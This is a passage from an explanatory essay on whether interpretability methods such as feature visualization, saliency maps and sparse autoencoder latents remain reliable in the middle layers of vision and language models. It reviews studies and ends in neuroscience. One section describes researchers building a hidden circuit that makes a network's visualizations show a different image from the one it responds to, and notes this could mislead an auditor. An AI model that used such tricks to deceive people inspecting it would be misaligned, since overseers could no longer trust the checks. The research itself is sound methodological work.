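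Some of the premises have exceptions. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors, which are early features, without a hypothesis to start from. Depth doesn't always rule out generating test cases, since Ameisen and colleagues could test every case in their addition experiment. But that experiment also supports the sceptics' view, because it showed that text examples had misled the researchers.

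### Intuitions from simpler systems

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned against applying intuitions about simple systems to complicated ones. Their example is the normal distribution. In one dimension, most values lie near the average, but in d dimensions a random point typically lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. This distance hardly varies from point to point, so the points form a thin shell with almost nothing in the middle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so almost every image of random noise lies about 388 standard deviations from the centre.

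This can mislead someone using feature visualization. Leavitt and Morcos take an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise. Optimizing an image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which is the centre of the distribution. The square looks nothing like the noise that makes the neuron fire in practice, so a researcher who trusted it would describe the neuron wrongly.

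Leavitt and Morcos think researchers should verify an intuition again each time they extend it. On this view, researchers who succeed in the third layer of a network must still check the tenth. They also want hypotheses that an experiment could contradict, and they show how to strengthen a vague one. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some is little evidence that the network needs them. Their strongest version makes two competing predictions. If the network relies on single neurons that detect curves, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If it relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons does.

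Researchers could run this experiment at any depth, but they have to decide which inputs contain the feature, which is much harder for lies than for something easy to identify, like round objects.

Some earlier evidence suggested that a clear description of a neuron can exaggerate its importance. One group had found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but another group removed it and found little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had themselves trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to certain classes, and found that the networks largely didn't need such neurons. But in another study of language models, removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. These experiments all concerned single neurons, so they give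 less reason to doubt methods that look for directions, such as sparse autoencoders.

### The broader critique

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can understand large models part by part at all. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation.

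Some critics compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where safety failures are often found.

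This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against a short description of one part, because the account of the curve detectors was not meant to explain the rest of InceptionV1. The argument would apply to the middle layers in particular if descriptions of single features needed more exceptions in deeper layers. That is plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of it.

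Hendrycks and Hiscott also list past disappointments. Researchers collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a convincing pattern, but in a different collection of text the same neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to carry out one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

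In the BERT case, the description depended on which dataset the researchers used. This matters most for the middle layers, where dataset examples are among the few tests that are still easy to run.

The essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong because it leaves out attribution graphs, which had correctly predicted some effects of changing a model's features, as in the Dallas example. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty. This does not require tracing circuits, but researchers still need an independent way to tell whether a pattern represents honesty.

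### Saliency maps that looked right

Their list of disappointments also includes saliency maps, which show how a method can gain people's trust by copying its input. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and researchers developed variants that look cleaner. One variant, guided backpropagation, works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at each step. It produces crisp pictures in which the animal stands out.

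In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input. A map that explains the trained network should change as its learned weights are replaced. The gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, however much of the network was random.

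In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained model. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird, so an outline of the bird seems like a good explanation.

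Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how edges get into gradient maps. The network slides one 3×3 filter over a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which nearby filter positions gave positive results. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

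*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about.

The proof looks at one small patch of the image, y. A random filter w is active on the patch only if w·y > 0, so every active filter points at least slightly in the direction of y. In all other directions, the active filters are as likely to point one way as the other, and these parts cancel out on average. This leaves

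E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] ∝ y/‖y‖,

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for an active filter and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation discards negative values, so it adds the active filters with positive weights, and each patch reappears in the map. The ordinary gradient adds them with positive and negative weights equally often, so its map is just noise.

Trained networks behaved much as this account predicts. Nie and colleagues changed a photo of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, another image classifier, labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the map from guided backpropagation hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps also stayed nearly the same when the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers but left the last few layers random. These maps reflected which patches the convolutional layers let through, though people had read them as explanations of the network's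 final decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, reports that the results of randomization tests depend on the data. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew what a correct map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed the modified tests on these images. This result may be consistent with Nie and colleagues' account, since a network that needs only one object could learn to filter out the others in its convolutional layers. The paper still says that a useful map has to depend on the model, and notes that in general nobody knows what a correct saliency map would highlight.

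Feature visualization is less prone to this problem because it usually starts from random noise and has no photograph to copy. Researchers have since tested sparse autoencoders by comparing trained and random networks, but feature visualization needed a separate test.

### Two ways to fool feature visualization

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first asked whether someone could build a network whose visualizations were wrong. They started with InceptionV1, whose last layer has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They wanted to add a unit A that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a donut when a researcher visualized it.

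To do this, they trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the visualization process. This is an easy task, because the process starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. They then added three units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The circuit has six units, A through F, and a constant k that is at least as large as any response of D or F. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. During visualization, E = 0, so B equals D, C is 0, and A responds to donuts.

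Geirhos and colleagues repeated the trick for every unit in the last layer, so that each one showed another unit's visualization. They could also make units show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its highest-scoring label was correct, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The drop came from errors in E, which was correct 99.49% of the time.

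Their second trick didn't need a classifier, and they tried it on a randomly chosen middle layer of another network, ResNet-50. Visualization usually drives a unit far beyond the activations that photographs cause, so the researchers added units that were inactive at ordinary levels and controlled the visualization at higher ones. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy didn't change. The trick also worked in an earlier layer, so being closer to the input doesn't protect a layer from it.

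Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit that detects visualizations. Someone who wanted to mislead an auditor might build one, but Geirhos and colleagues used it mainly to show that, as a matter of logic, a network's behavior on photographs doesn't determine what its visualizations look like. They still needed to find out whether a normal network's visualizations fail to reflect its behavior on photographs.

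### The similarity test

For that test, they went back to an unmodified InceptionV1 and visualized units in its last layer. They chose this layer because training fixes what its units stand for, so they knew which photographs to compare with each visualization. They wouldn't have known this for a unit in the middle.

They reasoned that a good visualization of "cat" should pass through the network in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. Paws, for example, should activate the same units in both. At each layer, they used rank correlation, which measures whether two images put the layer's units in a similar order of activation. They then rescaled the result:

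score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the visualizations are processed as similarly to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means they are processed no more similarly than photographs of different classes are.

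The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. So in many middle layers, a visualization of a cat was no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza or airplanes were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

They tested whether the visualizations failed only because of their strange appearance by using photographs from two other datasets, one of which shares no categories with ImageNet. In nearly all layers, two photographs of the same class from these datasets were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although visualizations may be far stranger than any photograph.

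The test covered only ten classes, with ten visualizations of each, in one network. It also compared whole layers, including units that have nothing to do with cats. A visualization with no background could activate the right cat units and still differ from a photograph in almost all the others, which could explain part of the low score. But photographs of cats have different backgrounds too, and they still resembled each other more.

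### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even if a visualization shows the exact inputs that make a unit respond most and least, researchers may know very little about how the unit responds to anything in between.

For example, take f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ for x between 0 and 1. Both increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.9, f is 0.9 while g is only about 0.12. If x measures how closely a picture resembles the visualization, a unit that computes f responds strongly to a close match, while a unit that computes g barely responds. Someone who knows only the responses at the two extremes can't tell which unit they have, and any prediction for x = 0.9 will be wrong by about 0.39 or more for one of them.

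The theorem extends this to several kinds of function, including neural networks and functions that only ever rise. Take any function f of one of these kinds and any rule for predicting its values from its two extremes. There is always another function of the same kind, with the same extremes at the same inputs, for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum response is never off by more than half the range. In the worst case, knowing which inputs produce those extremes doesn't reduce this error. It doesn't even guarantee that someone can predict whether a response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger assumptions can help, such as knowing that the function changes slowly or that it is a straight-line function of a single input.

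This limit applies to early units as much as to deep ones. For curve detectors, researchers could use drawn curves to measure the responses between the extremes. They can't do the same for an abstract feature without a way to generate intermediate cases, which strengthens the sceptics' first premise.

The theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks contain units like g. Geirhos and colleagues left this open because answering it would require a much better understanding of what training produces. In earlier experiments, though, people who saw a unit's visualizations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly activated it, although they did better with photographs as examples. The Brendel Group's *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, a summary of an experiment on image classifiers, concludes that visualizations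 give people less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

Simpler units may also be easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the optimization changed direction at the start. People found units with sharper turns harder to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Another measure, how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability. If units near the input are generally simpler in this sense, the finding would help explain why the methods did well there, but the experiment didn't compare layers.

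### Replies to the evidence against feature visualization

Defenders can say they never offered visualizations as complete explanations. Olah and two colleagues wrote in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that the method would never be completely satisfactory by itself, and warned that one image may show only one side of what a unit responds to. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* compares a visualization to a variable name in a computer program, which is easier to remember than a number but doesn't describe everything the variable does.

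This is a good reply to the theorem, which is about predicting a unit's whole behavior, but a weaker one to the similarity test, because *Feature Visualization*, like *Zoom In* after it, presents optimized images as evidence of what causes a unit to fire. An optimized image that activates a unit by an unusual route may show a cause that plays no part when the network processes photographs.

Another reply is that researchers combined visualizations with other evidence. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from mixed4a, the layer after the curve detectors. One unit's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then optimized several images at once and pushed them to differ. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon similar in colour and texture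 to dog fur.

Geirhos and colleagues agree that researchers should use several methods. They recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. This reply is strongest for the curve detectors, which seven kinds of evidence supported, and weaker where the other tests are harder to run. Dataset examples can't replace those tests by themselves, because the theorem also applies to collections of the most activating examples. Looking at photographs across the whole range of activation helps, but someone still has to recognise what the photographs have in common.

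Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test covered only visualizations of last-layer units, where the result might be worse than elsewhere. An image optimized for a last-layer unit passes through the whole network, which leaves more room for it to activate the unit in an unusual way. There may be less room for this with curve detectors, which have only a few layers below them. But if the problem comes from the number of layers, it should get worse with depth, which would put the middle layers somewhere in between. A test of last-layer units alone can't establish whether the problem gets worse with depth.

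The fault could also lie in how researchers usually make visualizations. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image z that maximizes

f_v(z) − λ‖f_ℓ(z) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖.

The first term is the response of the chosen feature. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes moving the activations in some layer ℓ away from those of the original photograph. In a version of the similarity test, conventional visualizations again did badly. The new images were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other.

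This shows that optimized images can follow a natural path, but the method makes success likely by starting from a photograph and penalizing changes to its activations. A natural path also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out about their own test. If a unit detects grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow standing on grass, the image would pass the test but still mislead people.

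*Feature Accentuation* also reports a test with people, which used features inside the network and photographs that activated them in unusual ways. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would activate the feature strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with dataset examples and 58.4% with the new images. The improvement was statistically significant, but even with the new images participants were wrong more than 40% of the time.

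### A fair test on middle units

To run the similarity test on middle units, researchers would have to replace the class labels. They could instead group photographs by whether they activate the unit strongly, moderately or not at all. The similarity between two strongly activating photographs would set the top of the scale, and the similarity between a strongly activating photograph and one that doesn't activate the unit would set the bottom. The comparison should cover only the layers below the unit and give more weight to the parts of those layers that affect it, so that irrelevant backgrounds count for less. If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, researchers should compare its visualizations with the cat photographs and the car photographs separately.

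A good score would show that the visualization activates the unit in a normal way, but the description of the unit could still be wrong. In a second stage, one person should therefore describe the unit from the visualization alone, and another should use that description to predict the unit's responses to new photographs. Some of the photographs should produce moderate responses, where units like f and g differ most. Researchers would compare the results with those for descriptions based on dataset examples. They would also test units from an untrained network to see how often people find convincing descriptions where the network has learned nothing. They could then remove the unit and check whether the network gets worse on inputs that fit the description, as Leavitt and Morcos propose.

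The same test should also be run on curve detectors, without using the drawn curves that made them easy to check. If the sceptics are right, the descriptions should do well on curve detectors and get worse with depth. If the descriptions do equally well in the middle layers, success near the input is a better guide than the sceptics think. The descriptions might also do badly on curve detectors, which would suggest that confidence in those units came mainly from the drawn curves and the weights.

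## The view that missing checks matter more than depth

Category units are the deepest units in an image classifier, and a concept like "beagle" has no simple definition in pixels. Yet researchers can check a description of a category unit more easily than a description of almost any unit in the middle layers, because they already know the category unit's label.

The third view holds that researchers should trust a method where they can compare its descriptions with something they already know. They can do this near the input, using drawn stimuli and token lists, and near the output, using labels or the vocabulary. On this view, the middle layers are hard because neither set of comparisons reaches them, and their distance from the input matters little in itself.

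This view makes two claims. The first, which few people would dispute, is that nobody can know whether a description is right without some way to check it. The second is that methods don't get worse just because a layer is deeper. Researchers can test the second claim by comparing results across layers. Steady results would support the view that the methods carry over, and a decline with depth would support the sceptics. If missing checks matter more than depth, results should depend on what the test uses as its reference point, so a method could do well on one test and badly on another at the same layer.

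### What people can recognise at different depths

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people on randomly chosen units from nine vision models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. When the example images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time.

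The researchers averaged the results for each layer and correlated them with the layer's position. Most models showed no substantial correlation. The clear exceptions were two versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. People understood the later layers in both much better than the early ones. The same architectures showed much smaller correlations when trained on ImageNet alone, so the effect of depth seems to have depended on the training data.

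A weak correlation doesn't mean that all layers are equally easy to interpret. If five successive layers scored 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation with position would be zero, even though the middle layer was the hardest. Zimmermann and colleagues also left out the first convolutional layers, because researchers can read those filters directly. This excluded the layers near the input where interpretations can best be checked.

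The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy task, in which the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. The researchers repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and participants who saw feature visualizations did little better than chance.

Single neurons may also be the wrong units to test, since many of them mix several features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, gave people a similar task with neurons and with directions spread over many neurons. To find the directions, they approximated a layer's activations as

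A ≈ Z Dᵀ,

where each row of A holds the activations for one image, the columns of D are the directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. No entry in Z or D can be negative. For each of 80 neurons per model, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

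They also tried to prevent participants from answering correctly just by recognizing the category of object. If a unit responds to fish scales, its strongest images show fish and its weakest might show dogs, so participants can pick the right photograph without noticing the scales. In two of their three experiments, they matched the categories of the strongest and weakest images as closely as they could, though they say this only partly worked. In those experiments, participants were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for neurons in ResNet50. In another classifier, VGG16, they were right 81.5% of the time for directions and 77.1% for neurons.

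The advantage of directions grew with depth. Accuracy for directions correlated with depth at 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If abstraction alone made features hard to recognise, directions should have become harder to recognise in deeper layers. Some of the difficulty of deep neurons therefore seems to come from mixed features, which a better method can separate.

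This result counts against a steady decline, but correlations of this size account for only about 12 to 14% of the variation between units. The deepest layers of an image classifier are also close to the labels, and their features tend to involve objects and parts that people already recognise, which may be why people do well there. A general upward trend could also hide a dip in the middle layers.

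Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* how much the forced choice itself contributes to scores. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which gave almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could rule out the wrong photograph. With the original examples, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score was 27 points above this baseline and ResNet-50's was 23. If the baseline also differs between layers, some apparent effects of depth could come from the task.

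Their main experiment avoids the forced choice. Participants saw examples of a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance. The study covers only the last representation of each of six vision transformers, so it doesn't compare layers, but it does show how much results can vary when depth stays roughly the same.

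Scores varied a lot between models. A model trained on labeled images scored 86, while four foundation models of similar size, which learn from broad data without those labels, scored between 71 and about 79.6. The best predictor of a model's score was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models. Six models is a small sample, but depth does not easily explain a gap of up to 15 points at the same end of the network.

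In a separate task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score. A researcher who relies on a feeling of understanding could therefore be most confident where the descriptions are worst.

### Early features that only looked unreadable

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such models. They first rated 640 visualizations per layer without knowing which showed latents and which showed neurons. Sixteen people from outside the field did a similar rating. Both groups found latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

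The ratings were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle. Kim and colleagues found that middle latents often represented ideas that took much effort to recognise, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. A correlation with depth could miss this dip in the middle layers. The dip fits the third view, but also the sceptics' view, since a vanishing point is more abstract than an edge.

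The early layers support the third view more clearly. The researchers annotated 200 latents per layer, about 6,600 in all, and found that early latents which had seemed uninterpretable made sense when people could see the patch that activated them most. One latent in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner lines up with the grid of patches, but not when the grid splits it across several patches. Someone who sees only whole images would find it hard to tell why the latent responds to one corner and not another.

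People could interpret these latents once they had the right comparison, although the latents were just as simple and just as close to the input before anyone looked at the patches. In the second layer, Kim and colleagues also found latents that each responded to a curve at a particular angle and together covered the full circle. The tuning test for InceptionV1's curve detectors therefore worked in a very different kind of network.

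### When descriptions do worse near the input

If simplicity were enough to make a feature easy to describe, automatic descriptions should be best in the early layers. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, found the opposite. They built a test for methods that describe a neuron in words. An image generator draws pictures that fit the description, and the test compares how strongly the neuron responds to these pictures and to ordinary photographs. One of their two scores is

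AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m),

where a is the neuron's response to one of n ordinary photographs and b is its response to one of m generated pictures. A score of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more than every photograph does, and 0.5 is what a random description would get.

Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output neurons, whose labels they knew. In four classifiers, correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. They then used the test to score four description methods on 50 neurons from each of five layers of the classifier ResNet18. Scores generally rose towards the output, though less clearly on AUC than on the difference in average activation. Two of the methods, MILAN and FALCON, stayed close to chance.

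The low scores in early layers could mean that the descriptions were wrong, but the test could also have failed. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators are good at drawing a submarine but bad at drawing "white areas". The test also compares the generated pictures with photographs, almost all of which contain edges. Even a correct description of an edge detector might therefore not produce pictures that activate it more than photographs do, in which case an AUC near 0.5 would not show whether the description was correct.

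In effect, the test uses words for objects as its reference point, which lies near the output. Tests with drawn curves use the input as theirs, and they gave excellent results in early layers. Two sound tests can therefore rank the same layers in opposite orders. Validating the first test on output neurons doesn't settle which test to trust for an early neuron, because using the first test there already assumes that it transfers.

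### Reading a latent against both ends of a language model

In language models, both ends use the same vocabulary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used this to test latents without running any text through the model. Besides the direction dᵢ that it adds to the reconstruction, called its decoder direction, each latent has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines which activations turn it on. Liu and Deng compared each with the nearest vocabulary matrix:

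input scores = eᵢ W_Eᵀ

output scores = norm(dᵢ) W_U

Here W_E is the token embedding, W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The input scores estimate which tokens would activate the latent, and the output scores, a form of the logit lens, estimate which tokens the latent would promote.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cutoff at the median of one layer, using a layer two thirds of the way through the model for output scores and an early layer for input scores. The share of latents that passes therefore depends on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-9B, the average pass rate for output scores was 25.6%, but it ranged from about 50% with looser cutoffs to 10% with stricter ones. The overall pattern across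 layers hardly changed.

In two Gemma-2 models, many latents passed in the first layers, fewer in the middle layers, and more again towards the end. Both kinds of score showed this pattern because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the encoder and decoder directions of its latents are usually similar.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, the U split into two curves. The share of latents passing on output scores rose steadily from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the final layer. The share passing on input scores was very high at first and became negligible after the first third of the model. The curves crossed at layer 11, where less than 1% of latents passed either test.

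A researcher who used only output scores on Llama would conclude that its early latents had no clear meaning, although the input scores show that many of them recognise particular tokens. This is the third view's best evidence from language models, because switching between input and output scores reverses which layers look interpretable. The gap between the two ends falls about a third of the way into Llama, not in the middle, so no one could have predicted its location from layer position alone.

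Liu and Deng also used Llama-3-70B to judge whether the top five tokens of each latent formed a coherent group, and its judgments largely matched their classification. But they gave the model only the tokens, so the match confirms that the groups are coherent, not that the latents mean what the tokens suggest. The comparison also left out borderline cases, since it used only latents that had passed all three criteria or failed all three.

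### Do the predicted tokens change?

Ablation is a more direct test. Liu and Deng sampled up to 100 semantic latents from each of several layers and found the text that activated each one most. They set the latent to zero at that point and measured how much the model's score for its top predicted token changed. They compared each latent with one from the same layer that had failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

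The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent. This is good evidence that output scores can predict what a latent does. In Gemma-2-9B, the semantic latent's median effect was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Latents near the end of the model may have larger effects partly because fewer layers remain between them and the output.

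The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The two latents were matched on the length of their decoder directions but not on how strongly they were active. The semantic latent was at its peak, so removing it may have removed more. The measured token was also the semantic latent's own predicted token, which the other latent had no particular reason to affect. Semantic latents also changed the model's predictions more over the whole vocabulary, but the difference in activity could have contributed to that too.

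The experiment tests only the output side. Setting a latent to zero removes what it adds, but can't show whether the input scores correctly predicted what turns it on. In Llama, the experiment tested only layers between 16 and 30, well after the point where both curves were close to zero, so it doesn't cover Llama's early token detectors or the gap between the two ends.

### What latents in the middle might be doing

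Latents that match no group of tokens could still affect how information moves through the model. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from that token and earlier ones, and uses the result to decide where to take information from. Liu and Deng projected decoder directions onto the queries and keys of the next layer. The score between latent i as a query and latent j as a key is

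sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the projections and d is their number of dimensions.

In both Gemma-2 models, the combined scores were negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, roughly the reverse of the U-shaped pattern for tokens. Llama's scores were negative almost everywhere, but were also largest in magnitude in the middle layers. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the final distribution of attention unchanged, so the sign matters less than it seems.

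Liu and Deng then looked for query specialists, latents that would give more than 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents qualified, compared with about 10% in Llama. In 93–100% of pairs, removing a specialist changed the attention pattern in the head where it specialized more than removing a matched latent did. The selection simulated attention across all the thousands of latents in the dictionary, whereas only a few hundred might be active on a real token. But the ablations used real text, so the effects don't depend on that simplification.

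This makes it harder to dismiss latents that fail the token tests. Some of them measurably help direct attention, although a researcher can't tell from this what they represent. For example, a latent for "this statement is false" and one for "this word begins a list" could both redirect attention in the same head.

Liu and Deng also found that latents can sometimes both have a meaning and direct attention. Semantic latents tended to have lower attention scores than other latents in Gemma-2 and in Llama's later layers, but could have higher scores in Llama's early layers. Latents therefore don't simply switch from having meanings to directing attention in the middle layers.

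### Why the results seem to conflict

The vision and language studies used different tests, so their differing results about which layers are interpretable do not necessarily conflict. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what a unit's images had in common. Kopf and colleagues tested whether images generated from a description of a neuron activated that neuron. Liu and Deng tested whether a latent matched a group of tokens. A layer can do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

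Even tests of the same descriptions can disagree about which layer has the better ones. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe latents, rewarding it when another model could use a description to write text that activated the latent. Their main comparison includes two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between those layers, the share of generated texts that activated the latent fell from 58.4% to 52.3%, while the score for predicting which inputs activate it rose from 68.0% to 77.7%.

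A low score on a token test is particularly easy to misread. Suppose 70% of the latents in a layer have a clear meaning, half of those concern particular tokens, and only the latents that concern particular tokens pass the test. The pass rate is then 35%. If 70% of the latents in a deeper layer also have a clear meaning, but only a tenth of those concern particular tokens, the pass rate falls to 7%. About two thirds of the latents that fail in the deeper layer would have a clear meaning that the test can't detect.

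The same 7% pass rate could also come from a layer where nearly all the other latents are meaningless. The test can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't support the assumption that every failed latent represents an abstract idea.

### How the other views would answer

People who think the methods carry over can reply that the middle layers have more checks than the third view allows, because weights connect them to features that researchers already understand. Liu and Deng's attention experiments show that such weights can predict real effects without reference to a vocabulary, and the swap from Texas to California tested a middle step against known geography. On this view, understood features near the input and output can help check features further inside the network than direct comparisons can. The reply is strongest when the task has a known intermediate answer and the chain of connections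 is short enough that errors don't build up.

Sceptics can reply that missing checks and abstraction are much the same problem, because a definition in pixels or tokens both makes a feature simple and supplies the test. Curves had both simplicity and an available check, so success on them can't show which made the difference. Sceptics would also expect Kim and colleagues' lower ratings in the middle, since the ratings came from people who found those ideas hard to recognise.

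Some abstract features can still be checked. Category units in the last layer are abstract but have known labels. Ameisen and colleagues' addition features had no simple token definition, but the researchers could run every possible sum. Researchers could therefore test the methods in both cases, but being able to test them didn't make them reliable. Visualizations of category units failed the similarity test, and the first labels for many addition features turned out to be wrong.

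Supporters of the third view could blame any poor result in the middle layers on a poor test. To avoid this, they would have to predict that a method does about as well on middle-layer features with a known answer as on similar features near the input or output. In a small example from Liu and Deng's ablations, among latents in Gemma-2-9B that passed the token tests, the semantic latent had the larger effect in 92% of pairs at layer 5, 97% at layer 20 and 100% at layer 40, so results were no worse in the middle than near the start. But these were the middle-layer latents most closely connected to particular tokens, and the abstract ones might behave differently.

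## What neuroscience found in sensory and association cortex

Neuroscientists moved from studying features near the senses to studying abstract ones decades before anyone tried this with language models, and people on every side of the dispute cite their experience. They began in primary visual cortex, or V1, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Association cortex lies further from the senses and combines what an animal sees with its memories, goals and rules. It roughly corresponds to a network's middle layers.

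### Orientation tuning in V1

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns onto a screen. Spots of light, which excite cells in the retina, had little effect on these neurons. Then one cell fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into the projector, and they realised it was responding to the faint line cast by the slide's edge. The cell fired only when the line was at a certain angle. Many other cells in the area each responded most strongly to lines or edges of one particular orientation.

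A tuning curve describes this kind of preference. The experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, keeps the rest fixed and plots the neuron's average firing rate. For orientation, the curve is often close to a bell shape:

r(θ) = r₀ + A exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

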